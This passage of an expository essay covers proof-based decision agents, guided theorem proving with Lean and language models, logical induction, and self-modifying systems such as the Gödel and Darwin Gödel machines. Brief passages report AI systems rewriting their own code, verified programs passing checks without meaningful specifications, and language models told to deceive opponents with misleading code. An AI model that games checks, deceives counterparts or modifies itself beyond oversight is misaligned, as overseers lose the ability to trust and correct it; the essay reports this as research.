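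For FairBot, let p(k) be "two FairBots that search proofs of up to k characters cooperate with each other". Each one cooperates if it finds a proof of p(k) within k characters, so f(k) = k, which grows much faster than log k. When k is above the threshold, they cooperate. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether they would, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

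The proof that a FairBot needs is far shorter than its length limit, k. One general proof, of some fixed length N, covers every k above a threshold. The proof for a particular k is at most twice that length, plus a constant and about log k characters to write k. Even 10^100 takes only 333 digits to write in binary. But the theorem gives no value for N or for the threshold.

Critch then extended the result to any two programs that each cooperate when they find a proof that the other cooperates, however differently they are written. Each program's limit must now include an allowance that depends on the length of its opponent's code. The theorem permits a range of growth rates for this allowance. One is a little over 6 · ℓ · log₂ ℓ for code of ℓ characters, or about 60,000 characters for a program of 1,000. An exhaustive search can't get much past 30 characters. We can therefore use Critch's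 theorem to work out what such a search would find if it finished, but the theorem doesn't make the search faster.

Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their GL theorems also hold for length-limited programs with the right parameters, but in 2016 Critch described a bounded version of everything in GL as likely but still to be worked out. The details matter most where an agent relies on another agent's search failing. PrudentBot, for instance, needs a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that FairBot finds no proof within its limit of k characters. PA+1 has a fairly short proof of this. PA can also prove it when the search is finite, but Friedman and Pudlák's bounds for consistency statements suggest that its proof would have to be nearly k characters long.

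### What the formulas leave out

The calculation starts from formulas that someone has to write. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs agent2(), a disguised copy of the agent. If you add the equation "agent2() returns 1 exactly when agent() does", GL solves the problem immediately. But GL can't derive that equation from the code of the two programs, so the shortcut removes the search for consequences, but copies of the agent still have to be found.

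GL also has no quantifiers, as the LessWrong article *Modal combat* notes, so a formula can't refer to "every opponent" or "some number". Barasz and colleagues give the example of an agent that cooperates only with opponents it can prove nobody exploits. That agent is easy to describe in PA, but it isn't a modal agent.

GL tables also can't represent probabilities. Every sentence in a table is true or false at each level, so the table can't describe a predictor that is right 99% of the time, or compare a sure 1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of a million. Barasz and colleagues listed probabilistic reasoning among their open problems, and expected it to introduce all the complications of bargaining.

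Long computations cause a different difficulty. Suppose one-boxing earns extra in some world if the trillionth digit of pi is 7. An unlimited proof search would find the digit, since PA can carry out any finite calculation, but GL can only represent "the digit is 7" by a letter. One can fill in a table for each possible answer, which doubles the work for every such fact, but knowing which table applies still requires computing the digit.

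## Guided search for proofs

To recognize agent2() as a copy of agent(), an agent needs a proof about the two programs' code, and an enumerator would never reach that proof. When Slepnev conceded in 2010 that his algorithm was impractical, he suggested that a more realistic agent might be a "listener", which would accept proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory, instead of looking for them itself.

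A listener keeps only the cheap part of the work. Checking a candidate of L symbols takes on the order of L² steps, so a proof of 10,000 symbols takes about 100 million steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in under a second. To find the same proof by enumeration with 16 symbols, the computer would have to go through about 10^12,041 candidates. The supplier of the proof can use experience, guesswork or a neural network, since the checker will reject any proof with a mistake in it. (The checker won't reject a valid proof that is spurious, so it still matters which proofs the agent hears about.)

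*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a prover built at Amazon on the proof assistant Lean. EasyProver illustrates the gap between checking a proof and finding one. One Lean check takes about 0.2 seconds once the libraries are in memory, while finding the hardest proofs took a search by more than 300 AI agents.

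### Tactics

People who use Lean usually write tactics, which are commands that each carry out many small steps, instead of writing out axioms and rules one at a time. Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements that still need a proof, and a tactic replaces one goal with simpler goals or with none. When no goals remain, a small trusted program called the kernel checks the full proof that the tactics have built, so a faulty tactic can waste time but can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

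Pantograph's *Search*, a documentation page for a tool that lets other programs operate Lean, has a small measured example. The theorem is that "p or q" implies "q or p", for any statements p and q. The agent tries six tactics in a fixed order and has learned nothing:

- *intro* and *intro h* move a variable or a premise from the goal to the list of assumptions.
- *cases h* splits the assumption "p or q" into two cases, each with its own goal.
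- *apply Or.inl* and *apply Or.inr* set out to prove an "or" by proving its left or right side.
- *assumption* closes a goal that is already on the list of assumptions.

The agent finished in 16 steps and 0.77 seconds. The proof needs eight tactic applications: three to introduce p, q and the premise, one to split the cases, and two for each case. With six tactics to choose from, there are about 1.7 million sequences of that length. The agent avoids nearly all of them because it tries each tactic only on goals of a suitable form, and because Lean immediately rejects a tactic that doesn't apply. It can also solve the two cases separately, so the work for each is added rather than multiplied. Provers represent such a search as an and-or tree. *LeanTree* (2025) explains that the prover has to pick one tactic that works for a goal, then prove every goal that tactic leaves.

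The intended proof for one-boxing is no harder. In Lean, one tactic replaces the agent's output with 1 and another evaluates the program. Lean's definitions also avoid much of the overhead of bare PA.

Some tactics run a large search of their own. For example, *grind*, one of Lean's newer tactics, may make thousands of internal choices in a single proof, according to *Learned Interventions in Lean 4 grind* (2026).

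### How a learned prover chooses its steps

A prover can try every tactic in order when there are only six. But most useful tactics take arguments, such as the name of a theorem from Lean's library or a formula that the user has to invent, so the number of possible next steps is unlimited. *Nazrin* (2026) restricts the prover to "atomic" tactics, which leave a finite number of choices at every goal. More commonly, a neural network suggests a few tactics, as in *Aristotle* (2025).

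The prover in Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, is a good one to look at because its code, data and weights are all public. One network does two jobs. As the "actor", it reads a goal and proposes tactics. As the "critic", it estimates how deep the rest of the proof will be. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Go down the tree from the original theorem to a promising goal that the search hasn't expanded yet.
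2. Get tactics for that goal from the actor, run each one in Lean, discard the invalid ones, and add the resulting goals to the tree.
3. Pass the critic's estimates back up the tree to guide the next descent.

In the first step, the prover can't always take the branch with the best estimate, because the estimates may be wrong. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which also gives some weight to branches the search has rarely visited.

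Kripner and Straka trained the network on mathematical text and then on about 258,000 proof steps from Lean's library. They then ran it on about 97,000 further statements and trained it on the proofs it found. With 16 attempts per problem and 512 rounds of search per attempt, it solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test set, which consists of olympiad and undergraduate mathematics problems.

General-purpose language models now do much better than that. EasyProver uses Anthropic's Fable 5 with no additional training. The model can write long stretches of a proof, read Lean's error messages, and give a lemma to a new agent, which starts with a clean context and returns its result. By October 2026, EasyProver had proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition, and all six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

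### Branching and depth

The prover in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) tries 32 tactics at each proof state, expands at most 100 states, and can go up to 100 tactics deep, so one attempt tries at most 3,200 tactics. An exhaustive search with the same budget and choices would cover all sequences of two tactics and about 7% of the sequences of three. There are about 10^150 sequences of 100 tactics, and the guided search can reach that depth only because it ignores almost all of them.

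How well this works depends on how much probability the network gives to the right steps. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, proved a bound for one way of searching. Multiply the probabilities of all the steps on a path to get the probability π of the whole path. If the search always expands the path with the lowest ratio of depth to probability, it reaches a solution at depth d after at most d/π expansions. This is an adaptation of Levin search, with a learned probability in place of the weight 2^(−l(p)). For a proof of 20 tactics, the bound works out as follows:

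| Probability of the right tactic at each step | Expansions needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 1/32 (no guidance) | 2.5 × 10^31 |
| 1/2 | 21 million |
| 0.9 | 165 |

The bound still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but a good network reduces the base from 32 to about 1.1. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to 19 steps of a 20-step proof but 0.001 to the other, the bound rises from 165 to about 148,000. If it assigns that step zero probability, the search never finds this proof.

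The ratio includes depth because a search that always expands the most probable path may never reach a solution, even a fairly probable one, as Orseau and colleagues show. Suppose that half of the probability leads into an endless chain with no further choices. Every point on the chain has probability 1/2, so the search follows it forever and never reaches a solution with probability 1/4. Provers like NanoProof use other selection rules, so the d/π bound doesn't directly apply to them.

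### Proofs about programs

Counterfactual utility statements are claims about what a program returns. The closest task with measured results is program verification, where the prover has to show that code meets a formal specification.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 competitive programming problems in Rust. Each comes with an English description, a specification, working code, and a proof for Verus, a program that verifies Rust code. The benchmark tests whether a model can produce the specification, the code, the proof, or all three together. When it came out in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded at writing code for 97.51% of the problems, specifications for 57.16%, proofs for 13.82%, and all three for 6.76%.

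Loops are one reason the proofs are harder to write than the code. A loop may run any number of times, so the proof can't cover each pass separately. Instead, someone has to think of an invariant, which is a statement that holds before every pass and implies the desired result when the loop ends.

Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported proofs for the whole benchmark in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. They translated its code and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems (the collection had changed slightly), and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. In one problem, the code reverses the digits of a number, one digit per pass. The model's invariant was, roughly, that continuing the loop from the current state gives the expected answer. The model wrote the proof, about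 150 lines of Lean, in about two minutes.

The rise from 13.82% to 100% is only partly due to a better model. GPT-5.5 had one try per problem and no feedback. Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times, run Lean between submissions, and consult proofs it had already completed, although no theorem took more than seven submissions. Serbanuta and colleagues, who were testing their own company's tool, also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, with up to ten tries, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 49, but only 18 on the first try, so feedback from the checker clearly matters a lot. Progress has still been fast. On a different benchmark from 2025, all the tested models together solved only 26.8% of the Lean tasks, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

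The best provers still fail fairly often on harder collections. Ganguly and colleagues had an AI agent write Rust programs, which they translated into Lean with all the machine-level detail, such as numbers that overflow. A second agent read the Lean versions and stated properties of them. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000. The median file with an accepted proof has 104 lines. The longest proof they examine in detail is 1,167 lines long and relates two runs of the same program through six loop components. An agent might need this sort of argument in Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem, where it has to show that two different programs return the same number.

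*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested agents on whole software projects, with specifications people had reviewed beforehand. When the best agent also wrote the code, it proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Much of the difficulty came from proofs that build on other proofs. In the same mode, the other agents proved specifications that needed no helper lemma in 83.9% of runs, compared with 50.6% for those that needed a chain of four or more. Newer models have come out since, but a proof about a disguised copy of a complicated agent could easily require a chain that long.

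### When the search finds nothing

A proof file of 104 lines contains thousands of symbols, while enumeration can only reach about 30. Guided search can therefore make some proof-based decisions that were infeasible for Slepnev's algorithm. It works by skipping nearly every candidate, so the agent learns very little from an unsuccessful search. EasyProver left 943 of the sampled statements unresolved. Some may be false and others may just be hard to prove, and the failed searches don't show which. Establishing that no proof exists up to some length still requires exhaustive search.

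The agent can still stop safely if it also proves, treating its own output as an unknown value, that world() never returns more than the chosen action yields. Proving this second theorem is an ordinary verification task that a guided prover can attempt. The proof is easy for Newcomb's problem, but for harder choices it may take an enormous amount of computation, as it did for the tour of Sweden.

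Without such a theorem, the agent depends on which proofs the searcher finds first, and there are few guarantees about which those will be. NanoProof's training rewards shallow proofs, and the shortest proof about an action is sometimes a spurious one. Better guidance can also lose old proofs while finding new ones. When *Learned Interventions in Lean 4 grind* replaced some of *grind*'s built-in choices with learned ones, the tactic solved some new goals but failed on others it could previously prove.

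### Something to prove

A proof is also only as useful as the statement it proves. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on their output, so the verifier had little to check except that the code was well-formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a definition from the specification, though a program can state a sensible condition without doing so. The method's instructions didn't include a request for output conditions, so Vempaty and colleagues fault the acceptance rate as a measure rather than the method.

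Careful people also make mistakes when writing specifications. While building VeriContest, Xie and colleagues tested their specifications with deliberately wrong answers and found that 60 of the specifications were too weak. One, for finding the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

In a decision problem, the world program serves as the specification. Every benchmark above starts from a program or at least a clear description of one, whereas a real agent would have to write world() itself, including the predictor, the other players and its own place among them. A listener with game theory books has to do this too, because the theorems in them are about players in a given game and the agent must decide whether it is in that game. If the predictor actually fills the opaque box by tossing a coin, the proof that one-boxing pays 1,000,000 is still valid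 for Slepnev's program, but an agent that relies on it will find the box empty half the time.

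## Estimates and tests in place of proofs

A guided prover gives the agent nothing to act on when it finds no proof. People often make decisions without a proof. A programmer may be fairly sure that two programs return the same number long before anyone proves it, and an agent could also act on such an estimate.

### The mathematical intuition module

Wei Dai's "mathematical intuition module" was supposed to supply such estimates by taking a mathematical statement and returning a probability. A comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes how Slepnev's agent could use one. For each action a and each possible payoff u, the agent uses the module to estimate the probability of "agent() = a implies world() = u". It multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

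The commenter had once hoped to grade such modules by how much probability they give to false statements. This world shows why that isn't enough:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 1000
    return 5
```

Suppose the module gives 99% to "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1" and 99% to "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5". If the last 1% for each action also goes to small payoffs, action 1 comes out at about 1 and action 2 at about 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5 when it could have had 1,000. Both of the module's favored statements are true, the first because its premise is false. (The leftover 1% matters. If the module put it on 1,000 for action 1, the total would be about 11, the agent would take action 1, and the module would have been wrong.)

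This is the five-and-ten problem again, but a longer search no longer solves it. A module's positive outputs can all be correct while it still gives no weight to "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000". So an agent that replaces proofs with probabilities loses the guarantee that it will find the best action. Another commenter, to whom Dai had explained the module, concluded that the idea could be proved to work only by assuming the module is much better behaved than human mathematical intuition.

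Adding up the probabilities also wrongly treats statements about different payoffs for one action as mutually exclusive. If the agent takes action 2, *every* statement that begins "agent() = 1 implies" is true. Later proposals use conditional probabilities instead, such as the probability that world() = 1,000 given that agent() = 1. These sum to 1 over the possible payoffs, but they are undefined if the agent is certain not to take the action, and hard to check if it is nearly certain not to.

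### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory is little help in building a module, because it assumes that the reasoner already knows all of logic. If P implies Q, then Q must be at least as probable as P. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without computing anything.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this standard with one that a computer can meet. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, the list might hold every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The market has to set prices for sentences that aren't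 on the list yet.

A *trader* is a program that looks at the prices and decides what to buy and sell. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some way of assigning true and false that is logically compatible with the theorems proved so far. Suppose the market always sells "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, the trader risks a limited sum. From then on, it makes 50 cents a day forever.

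A *logical inductor* is a market that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable one exists, and that every logical inductor has these properties, among others:

- The price of each sentence settles down. Provable sentences approach $1, refutable ones approach 0, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.
- If a fast program can generate a sequence of theorems, the market learns to price them near $1 as they come up, however long their proofs are.
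- If no fast program can predict the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n.

The property about sequences of theorems is the most attractive for a decision-maker. If a fast program can generate a long series of disguised copies, a logical inductor would learn to assign high probability to each copy matching its original before a proof is available.

Traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, without sudden jumps, so that the market can price self-referential sentences. One such sentence is "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents." If traders could buy it whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would balance buying and selling. With continuous strategies, there is always a price at which trading stops.

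### Why nobody runs the published algorithm

On day n, the algorithm combines the first n traders on a list of all polynomial-time traders into one large trader, with limits on what each can lose. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. This replaces an exhaustive search through proofs with an exhaustive search through prices, because the algorithm lists possible sets of prices one after another and tests each against every combination of truth values. If the traders deal in 100 sentences, it has to test each set of prices against about 10^30 combinations.

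Faster code wouldn't remove all the delay. No computable function can give, for every theorem and every margin, the day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. A program with such a function could decide provability, because the price of an unprovable sentence eventually settles far enough below $1 for the program to detect. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the algorithm's "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". An agent with one decision to make also can't direct the algorithm toward its own world program, or toward any other chosen question.

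Unlike a proof, which settles a statement as soon as it is found, a statement's price is not guaranteed to be correct at any particular time. It may be badly wrong today and for an unknown number of days to come.

### Two obstacles to deciding with a logical inductor

Even if we could run a logical inductor, the natural decision rule would fail, as Garrabrant (2017) explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Under this rule, we use the market's prices to compute the expected payoff given each action, then take the action with the highest.

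One obstacle is that the agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It pushes the expected payoff of the $10 below $5 by making bets that count only if the agent takes the $10. The agent takes the $5, so the bets are void, and the trader gets its money back and does the same the next day. No other trader can profit by correcting the price, because a bet on what the $10 pays is never settled.

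Requiring the market to give each action some minimum probability, as a reader suggested, doesn't help, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. Garrabrant considers making the agent do this by choosing each action at random with a small probability ε. This works in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent ends up taking the $10 all but about ε of the time. But an agent that makes many decisions will eventually pick something disastrous at random.

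An agent that explores can also learn the wrong choice when someone is predicting it. Suppose the agent gets a large extra reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5, and the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent's own market. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with taking the $5 corresponding to one-boxing. The predictor can't foresee the random choices, so in the rounds where the agent explores, the prediction is the same whichever bill it takes, and taking the $10 earns $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10 almost always and misses the large reward. Proof search derived the connection between the choice and the prediction from the code, but exploration breaks that connection in the rounds used to compare the two choices.

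A commenter pointed out that the plain five-and-ten problem can also be fixed by making the market respect propositional logic and give probability 1 to whatever the prover has already proved. But logical induction is meant for decisions where finding the proof would take more computation than the agent has.

The other obstacle concerns updatelessness, the policy of choosing as if one hadn't yet learned certain facts. Let b be a bit, 0 or 1 with equal chances, that the agent knows and a very strong predictor doesn't. The agent again picks $5 or $10. If b is 1, it also gets $1,000 if the predictor expects that it would take the $5 if b were 0. Taking the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1 earns $507.50 on average. But an agent that chooses based on what it knows about b always takes the $10. If b is 0, $10 is more than $5, and if b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have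 done if b were 0. It therefore never gets the $1,000 and averages $10.

In ordinary probability theory, updateless decision theory handles this by going back to the agent's beliefs from before it learned b and choosing a whole policy. Garrabrant reports that nobody knows how to do this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs have no comparable starting point to return to. He compares this contrived-looking case to poker and to keeping secrets, where you may want to act the same way whether or not you have something to hide. An agent that could foresee the problem would also want to rewrite itself to use a different decision theory.

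### Learning from the rewards that arrive

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines only the reward the agent actually receives, so it avoids the question of what an untaken action would have yielded.

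The agent considers a list of *hypotheses*. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between promises and rewards in those tests must grow without limit.

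In other words, the agent may turn down a generous offer only if it has a record of that source breaking its promises.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, with payoffs scaled to fit between 0 and 1, one hypothesis is "take one box and expect the million". In Slepnev's world program, the agent gets the million every time it follows this hypothesis, so it can't build up a record against it. After some point, the agent's estimate must therefore always be at least a million. Since the agent may not overestimate in the long run, it has to earn a million on average, which it can do only by taking one box in nearly every round.

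The argument also holds if the predictor runs agent2(). The agent doesn't need to find the copy or prove anything about it, because it gets the million whenever it takes one box. Its tests are also part of a deterministic program, so a predictor that runs the program (or a copy) predicts them, unlike the random exploration in Garrabrant's example.

The theory also covers decisions where perfect self-knowledge leads to a contradiction. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would know its own choice, and would then want to switch to the other option. A BRIA learns that it gets 0 whenever it picks the second option, and settles on the first.

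Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that one that lost its wealth through bad luck is eventually tested again. The computation takes only slightly longer than running the hypotheses.

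The wait for a hypothesis to save enough to bid can be a much bigger problem than the computation. For example, the paper gives hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(n · i²) in round n. The tenth hypothesis on the list would then need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save up a bid of 1/2 if it had never won before. An allowance that shrinks like 1/√n would cut this to fewer than 700 rounds, though the agent might then overestimate its rewards for longer. With either allowance, a 100-bit program would wait far longer than the tenth hypothesis, because it comes at around place 10^30 if the list runs through all programs in order of length.

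A BRIA gives up any guarantee about a single decision. It could take both boxes for the first million rounds and still satisfy the definition, while an agent with the two intended proofs gets Newcomb's problem right the first time. It is also myopic, learning to maximize the current round's reward and ignoring later ones. In games between two BRIAs, the theory allows almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate or end up close to mutual defection.

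### Proving that a change is an improvement

The Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), uses proof search to decide whether to rewrite its own program. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, code and goals, and the available information about its environment. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the change now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. If it finds both, the machine makes the change, which may replace the searcher too.

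"Leaving the program as it is" includes continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that waiting isn't worth it. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources, and can't lead to a dead end that more searching would have avoided.

The searcher uses a form of Levin search to test programs that write proofs, rather than listing proofs by length, because a short program can write a long, repetitive proof. This is still slow if even the shortest such program is long. The machine also has to ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove, and for realistic software that is nearly all of them. For example, whether a coding assistant would do better with an extra tool for running tests depends on how the underlying language model behaves when given the tool, and nobody has axioms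 for that.

### Testing the change instead

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting program and replaced the proof with a benchmark. Their system starts from a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model itself stays fixed, and the agent rewrites the code around it. Each iteration goes as follows:

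1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own failures, propose a new feature, and write it into a copy of its own code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if its score went down.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The changes were sensible engineering, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The changes also helped a model not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet,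 the original agent solved 19.0% of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

The archive partly makes up for the lack of proofs. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, scores twice fell below the parent's before rising to new highs. A system that kept only its latest version did worse, because a bad change made the next improvement harder to find. A Gödel machine would need no archive, since it makes only changes that it has proved beneficial from its axioms.

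Individual changes are no longer guaranteed to be improvements, and the scores somewhat overstate performance. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to produce such a gap. Benchmarks can also omit important properties. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make a system's faults worse from one generation to the next.

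Later systems change how the search judges and produces new agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring an agent's whole line of descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's criterion, under which a rewrite's value depends on everything that follows from it, but the score is still an estimate.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the improvement procedure itself editable. The 2025 system used a fixed procedure, written for coding, to turn failure logs into instructions for the next change, and it did badly outside coding. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, its median test score was 0, compared with 0.59 after people adapted the procedure by hand. The new system reached 0.71 without that help, although its lead over the hand-adapted version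 wasn't statistically significant. Part of the gain from 0 came from learning to answer in the required format. On coding, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, roughly in line with its predecessor.

Some of what the system learned about making improvements carried over to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad problems. But Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, people also set the tests and the rule for choosing parents, and the system could not rewrite either.

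### Reading the other program without a proof

Programs that search for proofs about each other can cooperate safely, but only if their opponents can be written in a suitable form. Arbitrary code is much harder to handle. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

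Language models can now read such code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with comments and class names removed. It still scored 84.2% when every name in the code was replaced by a meaningless string, a change that would defeat CliqueBot.

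They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both players submitted a program that could read the opponent's code, and the programs played ten rounds. Before writing the next version, each player could study the opponent's last program and the results so far. Some players had instructions to deceive, for example by writing misleading code, but they didn't do substantially better than their opponents. The experiment covered only one model and two games.

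With o4-mini's accuracy on the masked code, a player would misjudge about 29 of the 239 strategies. A player that relies on such judgments loses FairBot's protection against exploitation, and an opponent can write its code to take advantage of the errors.

Glass dropped the code and ran a tournament between strategies written in plain English. One player decides whether to split a sum with the other or keep it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads both strategies and makes the decision. In this tournament, the strategy "share exactly when the other would share with me" also plays against itself. The rule is consistent with both players sharing and with both keeping everything. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate. Here the model decided that the players should share, but no theorem guarantees that another model would decide the same way.

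Under the payoffs in Glass's tournament, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. A cooperative strategy that the model mistakes for a selfish one therefore loses about five times as much as a player who shares with someone by mistake.

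## The argument for an ideal theory as a guide to heuristics

The commenter who in 2010 called Slepnev's algorithm too slow to run still thought the theory behind it worth having, as background in the search for practical heuristics. Written out, the argument is:

1. Nobody can run the ideal procedure.
2. An agent that has to act in practical time must therefore use heuristics.
3. People design and judge heuristics better once they have defined the solution that the heuristics approximate.
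4. So the ideal procedure is worth defining, even though nobody will run it.

The first premise is true of proof enumeration, although in easy worlds another method may find the same answer, as substitution does in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem. The second premise follows wherever there is no such shortcut. The third is about how research goes, so the evidence for it has to come from problems where people have long had both a definition and heuristics.

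Soares and Fallenstein (2014) apply the argument to decision theory in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They write that someone who can't formally state what it means to find the best decision is probably not ready to build heuristics that look for it. They care mainly about confidence, because a system that does well in tests may still meet situations that its builders never imagined. Their example is an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by trial and selection) to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have evolved one in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

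*Unbounded analysis* is the study of what a program would do with more computing power than any real machine could have. Its defenders point out that if you can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, you can't solve it with a limited amount, since any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one. But this argument only covers exact solutions, and a heuristic can be useful without solving the problem exactly.

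### Perfect chess and playable chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had a person hidden inside. He was right, but he reasoned more generally that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation determines the next, while a chess move doesn't determine the reply.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a procedure that deals with this by considering every reply:

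1. List every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. (The list is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.)
2. Mark each final position as a win, a draw or a loss.
3. Work backward, assuming that each player always picks the move that is best for that player, until the current position has a value too.

With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move and a reply give about 1,000 possibilities, so 40 moves by each side give about 10^120. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. (Dividing it out gives about 3 × 10^106.)

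Shannon then proposed a search that stops after a fixed number of moves and scores the positions it reaches with a formula. A queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each weak pawn costs half a point, and each available move adds a tenth. A king is worth 200, more than everything else together, so that the search treats checkmate as decisive. The program works backward from these scores as before. Looking two moves ahead for each side requires examining about a million lines, which takes one second at the same speed.

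This heuristic is the ideal procedure with a cutoff and a scoring formula added, and with a late enough cutoff it becomes the ideal procedure. So the definition clearly helped with the design, but most of the work remained. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov only in 1997, 47 years later, after several new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the result.

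The definition of perfect play helped less with judging chess programs. In 1997 nobody knew whether perfect play from the opening position led to a win or a draw, so nobody could measure how far Deep Blue fell short of it. People judged the program by its match against Kasparov, which required no such definition.

Perfect play isn't quite what a practical program should aim for. A chess position has only three possible exact values (win, draw or loss), while Shannon's formula gives a range of scores. Shannon thought a range was better because a position with an extra queen is easy to win, while one with an extra pawn may be very hard, even if both are winning. Two perfect players would agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. Against a human opponent, it helps to know which drawn positions people tend to lose, and the exact values don't include this.

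Shannon also pointed out that Poe had confused the ideal with a heuristic. Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that sometimes wins, so he took the Turk's occasional losses as evidence that it wasn't a machine.

### Measuring the distance to the best tour

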